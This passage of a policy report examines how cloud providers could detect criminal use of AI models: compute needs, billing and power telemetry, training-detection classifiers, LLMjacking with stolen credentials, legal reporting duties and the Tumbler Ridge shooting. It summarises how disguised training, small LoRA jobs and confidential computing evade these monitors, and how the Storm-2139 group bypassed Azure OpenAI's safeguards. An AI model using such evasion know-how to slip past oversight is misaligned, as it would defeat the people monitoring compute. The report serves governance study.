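A fixed limit on chips would therefore catch less misuse each year. Suppose an operation needs 760 H100s today, just enough to reach the November limit. If its needs fell 13-fold a year, it would need about 60 chips next year and five the year after. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI measured prices on general tests, and hacking may not follow the same trend. There is also a minimum number of chips, since they need enough memory to hold the model however fast it runs.

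Abilities that first require a data centre can also later run on home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card could run open models about as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

The UK institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If Epoch AI's delay also applied to hacking, open models small enough for a home computer would gain a new ability at most about eight months after larger ones, and perhaps at almost the same time. During any such gap, an offender without expensive hardware would have to rent machines or use someone else's service. Afterwards, monitoring by cloud providers could still affect attacks on many targets at once, but not a single attack run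 from a home computer.

The largest open models are also growing. Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's R1, which came out 18 months earlier. As long as developers keep publishing larger models, offenders who want the newest abilities will have to rent computing power, even as they become able to run models with last year's abilities on their own computers.

### What would settle the question

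Researchers could start by measuring how success at a harmful task changes with compute. Most current results give a cost in dollars, which depends on a company's prices and is a poor guide to how many chips an attacker would rent. In a more useful test, researchers would run an open-weight model without safeguards on rented machines and record the number of chips, their memory, the hours used and the success rate. They would then repeat the task with ten and a hundred times as much inference.

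Testers should give the same tasks to a large model and to the best model that fits on one gaming graphics card, and let the smaller model run for days or weeks. If the smaller model nearly matched the large one at finding software flaws, monitoring rented computers would do little to stop that kind of misuse. If it kept failing at steps the large model could manage, offenders would need to rent computers. Testers would have to repeat the comparison every few months, and measure hacking, fraud and biology separately.

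Laboratory tests cannot show which computers and models offenders choose. Police and companies that investigate attacks could record whether the offender used a home computer, a rented machine, a stolen cloud account or a managed model service, along with the model and the number of chips. Even a few hundred cases would help. Stricter checks on raw compute rental would miss most offenders if they used home computers or managed services, but providers would at least have a chance to notice them if many rented eight or more chips at a time.

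## What a cloud provider can detect

An offender who rents eight or more chips leaves records with the cloud provider. These records show who paid and how much computing power the customer used, but they rarely show what the customer used it for.

### From managed services to strangers' machines

A cloud provider can see the most when it runs a managed model service, because it can log and filter requests even if the model is open-weight. For example, a company that hosts Kimi K3 can add a classifier that blocks requests to write malware, whether or not the model's developer, Moonshot, supplied one.

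Reading a request does not always reveal its purpose. The owner of a program and a thief might paste in the same code and ask the model to find its security flaws. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem in July, when closed models refused to analyse records of a real attack. An offender can also spread requests over several accounts so that no single account looks unusual. If customers come through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, the company running the model may see the text without knowing who wrote it.

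In September, Ansari assessed 20 ways to oversee models in use and found that 15 rely on technology a major provider already has in production. This holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. Identity checks are also harder to apply to requests than to training, because a training customer is usually a large company with one long job, while a managed service receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs.

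Cloud providers that rent out raw compute can monitor how their machines are used, but by design they generally do not keep or inspect customers' code and data. This fits the promises that Amazon and Microsoft make in their terms. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three smaller firms, and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers typically collect customers' names, contact details, payment data and IP addresses, and sometimes identity documents. Providers also record which machines each customer rents and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data passes between them. Some record how busy each chip is. Providers use these records to bill customers, keep the machines working, and detect fraud and abuse. None of the large providers publishes exactly how it measures use.

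The smaller firms' policies list much the same kinds of information, but a small firm may have nobody to review it. Peer-to-peer markets, where a website matches customers with people who rent out their own machines, are even harder to oversee. The website has the customer's account and payment details, while the machine's owner can observe its power use and traffic. The owner may also be able to look at the customer's files, but someone with a single server is unlikely to check for misuse. It is unclear how much misuse takes place on these markets.

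### What the ordinary records reveal

Billing records are the most reliable signal, because the provider counts the chips and hours itself. Heim and colleagues think customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to falsify. The records show the total compute that Egan and Heim's scheme would measure, but not how the customer used it. At 40% of full speed, 32 H100s rented for 30 days perform about 3 × 10²² calculations, enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on nearly 800 billion tokens. A customer who spent the month running one copy of Kimi K3 on the same chips would get the same bill.

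The type of chip and the connections between machines tell a provider a little about what a customer is doing. A customer who rents tens of thousands of leading chips on a fast network is probably training a large model, since few other jobs need so many chips to work together. The purpose of a smaller group is harder to determine. Hyperstack needed four linked servers to run Kimi K3, but another customer might link four servers to fine-tune a model.

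A provider can also measure how much data enters and leaves a customer's machines, and which internet addresses they exchange it with, even when encryption hides the content. A large training run should exchange little data with the outside world, while a model that serves the public receives requests all day. But a customer who uses a model privately, on files already on the machine, would produce traffic more like that of a training run. A download of 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face might suggest that the customer had fetched Kimi K3, but it would not show what the customer wanted it for.

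Network traffic can also expose some harmful acts directly, such as when a rented machine sends bulk spam or probes strangers' networks. It would reveal little about someone who only asks a model for advice, because even a thousand long answers amount to a few megabytes of text.

A provider can use payment and identity data to link accounts, though not to distinguish training from inference. For example, twenty new accounts that pay with one card deserve a closer look. Customers can fake much of this information, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. A provider could do this for its few largest customers, but it would be impractical for everyone who rents a server.

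### How well power and chip activity separate training from inference

Training and inference put different physical demands on a chip. In inference, data passes forward through the model's layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The software then updates the weights. This update depends more on memory speed than on calculation, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second.

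In 2026, researchers tested several ways to detect these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They trained a classifier on these readings from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and measured the current ten million times a second, so their method does not rely on readings that the operator's software could falsify.

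Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but needed no examples of forbidden work, because the software learned what the chip's declared work looked like and flagged anything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm of AI training at the building's main power meter. They used a simulated data centre because they had no measurements from a real one.

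| Method | Tested on | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine kinds of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | Caught 43–87% of the best-disguised training |
| Probe on the power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 chip, 17 open-weight models | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% of one kind of disguised training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
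| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 chip, one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of recordings of hidden training | Can fail silently if hidden training contaminates the reference recordings |
| Building's power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger it |

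Detection works well on undisguised training. Operators can disguise training, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

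Both the chip readings and the power probe were least reliable when the customer trained only a small LoRA add-on and mixed that work with ordinary inference. This kind of training matters most for misuse, because someone who wants to remove a model's refusals may need only a short job. Even if the provider noticed the job, it would not know whether the customer was removing refusals or teaching the model to write notes in a hospital's style.

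Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms in a large data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 chips would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator.

Power draw is a poor guide to the amount of computation. The energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator can change. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in the number format the operator declares,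 and hidden work could use a faster one. A test schedule designed to conceal work from the power meter hid at least 41% of capacity. With the strictest extra conditions, such as letting an inspector rerun the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

Someone watching from outside the building would learn even less than the cloud provider. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 100 H100-class chips draw about 100 kilowatts and have no power signature that an outsider could recognise. Kimi K3 runs on about a third as many chips.

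### Why none of this shows what inference is for

A provider can use these methods to tell whether a chip is training a model, but most misuse of a downloaded model happens during inference. A chip's work during inference depends on the model, the length of the text and the number of requests it handles at once, so a chemistry teacher and a poisoner who ask questions of similar length would produce nearly the same bill, power draw and traffic.

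Models such as Kimi K3 are the one partial exception. They use only some of their weights for each piece of text, and the selection depends on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that reconstructed users' text from these selections. A provider that did this would be reading its customers' content indirectly, so the privacy objections to inspecting content would still apply.

### Why most alerts would be false

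Even a good detector of misuse would mostly flag innocent customers, because offenders are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers and 100 of them misuse the service. A detector that catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 95 offenders and 9,999 innocent customers.

It would correctly flag 95 offenders, but it would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 customers, or about 9,999 people. Of some 10,100 alerts, only 95 would be real, fewer than one in a hundred. The general formula for the share of real alerts is

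*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of customers who are offenders, *s* is the share of offenders the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent customers it flags.

At half an hour per alert, reviewing the whole set would take one person about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 innocent customers. The methods in the table do not detect misuse, so none of them comes close to meeting that standard.

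A second test could help. If it also caught 95% of offenders and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent customers, about 90 offenders and 100 innocent customers would still be flagged after both tests. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Both might wrongly flag a company that checks its clients' networks for security flaws, because its lawful work resembles an attack.

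The provider could also examine only customers who rent eight or more chips. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, including half of the 100 offenders. The same detector would then produce about 147 alerts, and 47 or 48 of them, about a third, would be correct. But the provider would not examine the other 50 offenders.

### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing prevents the provider from looking inside a suspicious machine. The chip encrypts data and code in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, so that the provider's software cannot read them. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer can check a signed statement from the hardware about what is running inside. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing.

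The provider can still see the bill, the power draw and the volume of traffic. Everyday monitoring would change little in raw compute rental, where large providers already promise not to look at content. But after an alert or a court order, the provider would have nothing readable to examine.

A managed service could lose more, because if a provider runs a model inside a protected area to assure customers of their privacy, its ordinary filters can no longer screen the requests. The provider would have to put the filters inside the protected area too and allow them to send out an alert. The proofs that Heim and colleagues hope customers will one day offer about their work would not help, because someone planning a crime would have no reason to volunteer them.

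### Work divided among providers

A customer who splits a training run between providers still has to move results between them, so a provider might notice large, regular transfers to the same outside addresses. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), detection would be difficult without information from the other providers. Newer training methods exchange results less often, so there is less traffic to notice. According to the same paper, it is also uncertain how often anyone would split a training run this way.

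A customer might also train a model for a month with one provider and then continue with another. Neither provider would see total compute use cross a threshold, but each could see that the customer was using compute fast enough to reach it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total. This helps detect large training runs, but not separate copies of a finished model running on different providers, because the copies exchange no traffic.

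### Stolen accounts

Identity checks also fail when an offender uses a stolen account, because the customer whom the provider verified is the victim.

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models at another organisation's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, describes how common it has become. It draws on investigations by Google and its security company Mandiant across several cloud and AI providers. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the thieves most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. The victims were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies.

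Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. At September's median price, $100,000 would rent about 1,200 H100s for a day. In one case, thieves sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

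The thieves used some of this access themselves and sold the rest. One illegal service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million in costs to one victim company. Its customers never had to prove their identity to the cloud provider. The provider could still read their requests in principle, but the requests would appear under the victim's name, mixed with those of other buyers.

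Thieves also look for companies' own AI servers that are open to the internet. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy servers run by security researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The researchers traced the attacks to a campaign that found exposed systems, tested them and sold access to them.

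Neither report shows what the buyers did with the models. Some may have planned attacks, while others may just have wanted a cheap subscription. The reports do show that even if a rule required every customer to prove their identity, offenders could buy access another way for less than the price of renting one H100 for a day.

Stolen accounts are easier to detect than most misuse, because a provider can compare an account's activity with its past use. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used. A sudden charge of $100,000 at a company that normally spends $2,000 a month is also a strong warning, whatever the requests contain. The customer wants this warning, so the provider does not have to choose between security and the customer's privacy. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of AI services as a critical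 security incident, set spending caps, limit what each access key can do, and use login methods that resist phishing.

Spending caps would limit the amount stolen from each victim, but a thief could take a little from many accounts. The caps would also do nothing about an offender who opens an account and pays the bill.

### Proposed remedies and how ready they are

In April, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of several of these tools in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari judged that providers can already use billing records, recognise training that customers don't disguise, and use power meters for rough detection of large computing jobs. Identity checks, and classifiers that withstand disguise, were judged to still need more engineering but no new science. The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari have since supplied some of the missing evidence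 on disguise, though not from a working commercial cloud.

Goemans and colleagues consider a compromise in which software automatically reviews a few selected logs. Of the proposals, this one is aimed most directly at misuse. A managed service could add the review to its existing filters. A provider that rents out raw compute could use its usage records alone to spot the sharp rise in compute that the software would look for, but a business launching a popular product would cause the same rise.

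Providers could also share alerts, so that a customer banned by one could not just move to another. They might exchange details of stolen cards, compromised accounts and addresses used in attacks. This would need little new technology, but it would need agreed standards and legal permission to share customers' data. Innocent customers would also need a way to correct mistakes, because one provider's false alarm could otherwise shut them out of every cloud. A shared list would still miss offenders who use a new victim's account each time.

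Chip-level checks are the furthest from use. One proposal would place thousands of small security circuits across a chip. Each would allow a limited amount of computation, then stop the chip until the owner obtained a new licence. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A second design puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a separate guard processor that could inspect everything going in or out. A third would adapt the counters that chips already have. This is the cheapest option but gives the weakest protection, because engineers designed the counters to find faults rather than to resist tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also notes that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust, and tests whether the timing of set calculations could reveal how busy a chip is.

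Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chip-level metering, and that the technology would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in April 2026, it would therefore reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would remain in use for some time after that.

These designs are mainly meant for cases where the chips' owner is not trusted, such as when one country wants to verify another's promises. A cloud provider owns its machines and already tracks their hours of use. A meter on the chip would give it a more exact count of calculations, but the provider could not use that count to distinguish harmless work from criminal work. The guard processor could in theory examine the data itself, but that would again mean inspecting customers' content.

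### What would settle the question

The published tests measure whether software can recognise model training. A useful trial would measure whether a provider can pick out people misusing a model from its ordinary customers, and how many innocent customers it flags.

An independent body could hire testers to open accounts with several providers and carry out agreed tasks with an open-weight model, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. One group would imitate offenders, for example by writing fraudulent messages to invented people or attacking a network built for the trial. A second group would do lawful work on the same machines, with the same model and about the same number of requests. The providers would know about the trial but not which accounts belonged to it. They would also look for misuse among real customers who had agreed to take part.

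Each provider should test at least three levels of access: billing and identity records only, then the machines' power, activity and traffic as well, and finally a narrow automated review of content. Comparing the levels would show how much detection improves with each loss of privacy. If the first two levels could not separate the two groups of testers better than chance, a duty to monitor raw rentals would achieve little unless it included content. The trial should include a large cloud company, a small rental firm and a peer-to-peer market, and repeat some tests with confidential computing switched on and with simulated stolen accounts.

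The number of innocent participants matters more than the number of pretend offenders. If the detector catches 95 of 100 pretend offenders, its true detection rate is probably between roughly 89% and 98%. But to be reasonably sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one customer in 10,000, the provider would have to test it on about 30,000 lawful customers without a false alarm. The organisers should also publish how long reviewers spent on each alert, since Amazon may be able to afford a detector that needs thousands of hours of human checking, but a firm with ten employees may not.

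## What cloud providers must, may and do tell the police

A cloud provider that suspects a customer of misusing a model can close the account, but American law restricts what the provider may tell the police. It must obey warrants and other valid orders, and must report child sexual abuse material if it learns of any on its machines. It may warn the authorities when someone's life is in danger. Otherwise it generally may not volunteer a customer's data. No federal law requires it to look for crimes. Some researchers want providers to report suspected misuse without waiting for the police to ask.

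### One case from first alert to trial

Suppose a man in Ohio rents eight chips from an American provider and uses a downloaded model to write extortion emails and code for breaking into small companies. The provider doesn't read its customers' files, so it learns of the problem when a victimized company reports an attack on its network from one of the provider's internet addresses.

The provider's staff review the account. They can see who paid, when the customer logged in and how much traffic his machines sent. The terms of service forbid illegal use, so the staff can suspend the machines without a court's permission. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars them from giving the customer's name and payment records to the police unless an exception applies, though they may give them to another company, such as a rival cloud provider. The Act doesn't stop the victim from calling the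 FBI.

An FBI agent then asks the provider to preserve its records. Under the Act, the provider must keep what it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agent renews the request. It doesn't have to create records it never kept. If the customer has ended the rental and the provider has wiped the disks, only the account records remain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have made providers keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, partly to help with police requests. This requirement applied only to foreign customers' records, so it would not have covered a customer in Ohio.

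To get the records, the agent must follow *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a section of the U.S. Code. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge, is enough for the customer's name, address, payment details and connection times. For more detailed logs, a judge must find specific facts suggesting that the logs matter to the investigation. For the content of files, large providers insist on a search warrant, although the section's text allows weaker orders in some cases. If the customer encrypted the files and kept the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data.

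Prosecutors could charge the customer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the break-ins and under extortion laws for the emails. The provider's records connect the attacking machine to an account, but prosecutors still have to prove who was using the account, since the offender may have stolen the password. The suspect's own computer may hold better evidence. In cases about abuse images, for example, Mai and colleagues note that a watermark can show which model produced a picture, helping investigators distinguish people who generated it from people who only downloaded it.

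### What a provider must report unasked

The police in this example heard about the customer only after he had attacked someone. American law requires a provider to make a report before an attack mainly when it finds child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and forwards reports to police in the United States and abroad.

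*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to report at $850,000, or $600,000 for a provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users. Repeat violations carry higher fines. The duty applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, including those that rent out raw compute. It does not require them to search for the material, and a company that never looks at its customers' files will rarely gain the knowledge that triggers the duty.

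European law goes further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place. This duty binds hosting services of every size, including small cloud providers that rent out chips, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms. As in the American law on abuse material, the duty depends on what the provider already knows.

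### What a provider may volunteer

The United States has no equivalent duty to report threats to life. The Stored Communications Act instead lets a provider disclose a customer's data, including content, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

Most fraud would not qualify, because it threatens people's money rather than their lives. An attack on a hospital's computers might qualify. Someone who spends months asking a model about viruses is a harder case, because the danger could be enormous but not immediate.

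Other exceptions in the Act let a provider disclose content with the customer's consent, or when it needs to protect its own rights or property. A provider may also tell the police about content it came across inadvertently that appears to concern a crime. A provider that ran software to search for misuse would find it hard to call the results inadvertent, so it would struggle to rely on this last exception.

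The table shows how these rules work for a company that runs a model and for one that only rents out machines.

| Situation | Managed model service | Raw compute rental |
|---|---|---|
| Police bring a valid warrant | Must hand over the requests and answers it has kept | Must hand over stored files, which the customer may have encrypted |
| The provider learns of child sexual abuse material | Must report it, and its filters may find some | Must report it, but seldom learns of it |
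| The provider suspects a threat to life in the EU | Must inform the authorities | Must inform them, but seldom sees anything suspicious |
| An emergency threatens someone's life in the United States | May disclose content | May disclose content, but often has only account and traffic records |
| The provider suspects fraud against other people | Generally may not volunteer content to the police | Generally may not volunteer content to the police |

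Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data processing, so courts may still disagree about how it applies to conversations with an AI model.

### When the data is in another country

If the man in Ohio had rented machines in Dublin, the FBI could still have obtained his files from the American provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American law must produce data it controls, even if it stores that data abroad. Congress passed the Act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland.

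Foreign law may forbid a disclosure that an American court orders. Congress acknowledged this conflict in findings printed in the U.S. Code, which present international agreements as a way to resolve it. Agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024. They let police in those countries send orders for evidence of serious crime to American providers without going through the U.S. government each time. By October 2024, British authorities had used their agreement more than 20,000 times, almost always to intercept communications as they happened.

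The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, works in a similar way. Authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also order it to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a request. Orders for content need a judge's approval and are generally available only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years and for some listed offences, including certain cybercrimes. Providers that disobey can be fined up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

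The regulation covers services for which storing data is a defining feature. This includes ordinary cloud accounts, but a firm that rents out chips with only temporary storage might argue that its service is not covered. Investigators who want a business customer's data should normally ask the customer first. They can go straight to the cloud provider if asking the customer would harm the investigation, as it would if the customer were the suspect.

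Neither law helps much against a provider in a country that won't cooperate. A provider that keeps few logs will also have little to give investigators from any country.

### What providers and governments do in practice

Microsoft has been unusually active against a group it calls Storm-2139. In 2024 it found that people had stolen customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, a managed model service, and had written software to bypass the service's safeguards. They sold the access to others, who used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

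In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

Microsoft could do this partly because it was a victim and partly because it ran the models and could examine how the group used them. If the group had run a downloaded image model on machines rented from Microsoft, the company would have had the account and traffic records but would not normally have seen the images.

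Some hosting firms attract criminals by ignoring complaints and police requests. A duty to report would achieve little against such firms, so governments have imposed sanctions, which stop law-abiding companies from doing business with them. In February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian firm that had leased servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. That July the United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. According to the US Treasury, Aeza then moved some of its infrastructure to a British company called Hypercore, which the Treasury sanctioned in November. Sanctions can make such hosting more expensive and less reliable, but officials have to keep identifying the new companies that sanctioned firms use.

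Ordinary police requests rarely concern business cloud customers. Microsoft has typically reported at most a few hundred requests about them every half-year, out of tens of thousands in total. Since 2017, the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to ask a company for its data before going to its cloud provider, unless this would endanger the investigation.

Government requests to AI developers are growing from a low level. OpenAI received 309 in the second half of 2025, not counting US national security demands. The total rose to 794 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account records and 62 of 75 requests for content, but only one of ten emergency requests. Companies have reason to check emergency requests carefully, because criminals have forged them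 to obtain people's data.

During the same six months, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about child abuse, roughly 160 for every government request it received. The legal duty to report and OpenAI's own searches thus produced far more disclosures than police requests did. OpenAI's request counts do not include warnings about violence that it volunteers to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

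A shooting in Canada has made such warnings a political issue. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police (The Canadian Press, 2026).

An automated system had flagged her messages about gun violence, and roughly a dozen employees reviewed them. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before it contacted the police. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law, and would have broken no American law in the same circumstances, because both countries permit but do not require emergency disclosures.

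O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. Reviewers no longer expect a user to state the target, method and time of an attack. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. It had discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

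*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's current process for handling possible threats. Software flags them, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the alert, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Canada's AI minister, wanting to know what the old criteria had missed, asked OpenAI to re-examine the messages it had flagged over the previous year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the minister that this work had already begun.

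### Whether a company can be liable for not warning

On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. They allege that reviewers recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders refused. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts the suit as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court. OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of the cases and wanted to argue them in British Columbia.

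The first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. No court has applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist has a professional relationship with each patient and is trained to judge danger, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through their messages. But OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages and considered them serious enough for a ban.

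Another claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and then did so carelessly. If the court accepts this claim, companies might respond by taking more care or by promising less.

A liability rule based on what staff knew would also give companies a reason not to monitor their users. A provider that rents out raw computing power has no flagged conversations and no reviewers, so it would face little risk of liability. If the shooter had used a downloaded model on her own computer, there would have been no alert.

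OpenAI also refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's use of its services, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order.

### Canada's proposed rules

British Columbia has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor, argued in a September report by The Canadian Press that existing criminal offences and the pending federal Bill C-34 would be enough for police and prosecutors.

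Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. If a user expressed an intention to hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to help. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the national police, the RCMP. The bill would make services disclose any criteria they use for contacting the police, but it appears to leave the decision to the services.

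Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, expects companies to take the duty to disclose their criteria as encouragement to report users. In an article for the Epoch Times, he argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make them report too much. He also thinks a service would have to scan all conversations to interrupt every dangerous one. The government replies that the bill doesn't require services to monitor proactively for all harmful content. Neilson is probably right about the scanning, though OpenAI already scans conversations voluntarily. His prediction about police reports is harder to judge, because nobody has written the commission's guidelines yet.

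The bill seems unlikely to affect companies that only rent out chips, because they do not operate chatbots. However, *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), by the digital rights group OpenMedia, warns that the bill could extend to cloud storage. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year.

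Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a lower threshold for contacting the police. He argues that internet companies handle almost everything people write, including files in the cloud, so a reporting standard for chatbots could spread to nearly all of it. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria for disclosure and how many disclosures they make each year. This requirement would not have changed OpenAI's decision in 2025, but it would have let outsiders criticise the criteria before the shooting.

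### Reports modelled on banking

Egan and Heim model their cloud scheme on the rules for American banks, which must generally report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they suspect a crime, usually within 30 days. The banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, and must not tell the customer.

A similar rule for cloud providers would list warning signs, such as a new shell company renting hundreds of chips or a machine probing strangers' networks. Providers would report matching customers to a central office, which could combine information from several companies. This might help because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* explains, offenders often use several models and websites so each company sees only part of an operation.

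Van Dort proposes a different system for threats of violence, based on the CyberTipline. Providers would have to send serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. Companies would no longer have to make that decision, which they are poorly placed to make, and armed officers might visit fewer innocent people.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of its reports. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

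Bank reports can be useful even if few are followed up, because investigators search old reports when they already have a suspect. The criminal investigation branch of the US tax agency has said that in more than 80% of the cases it recommended for prosecution, the main suspect appeared in a report that a financial institution had filed. That figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, and it doesn't measure how many cases would have failed without the reports. Still, bank reports seem more useful for building cases than for stopping crimes in progress, and cloud reports might be too.

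The incentives favour too many reports. Suppose filing a report costs a provider *c*, and failing to report an offender leads to a fine *F*. A provider that wanted only to minimise its costs would report any customer whose chance *p* of being an offender satisfied

*p* > *c* / *F*.

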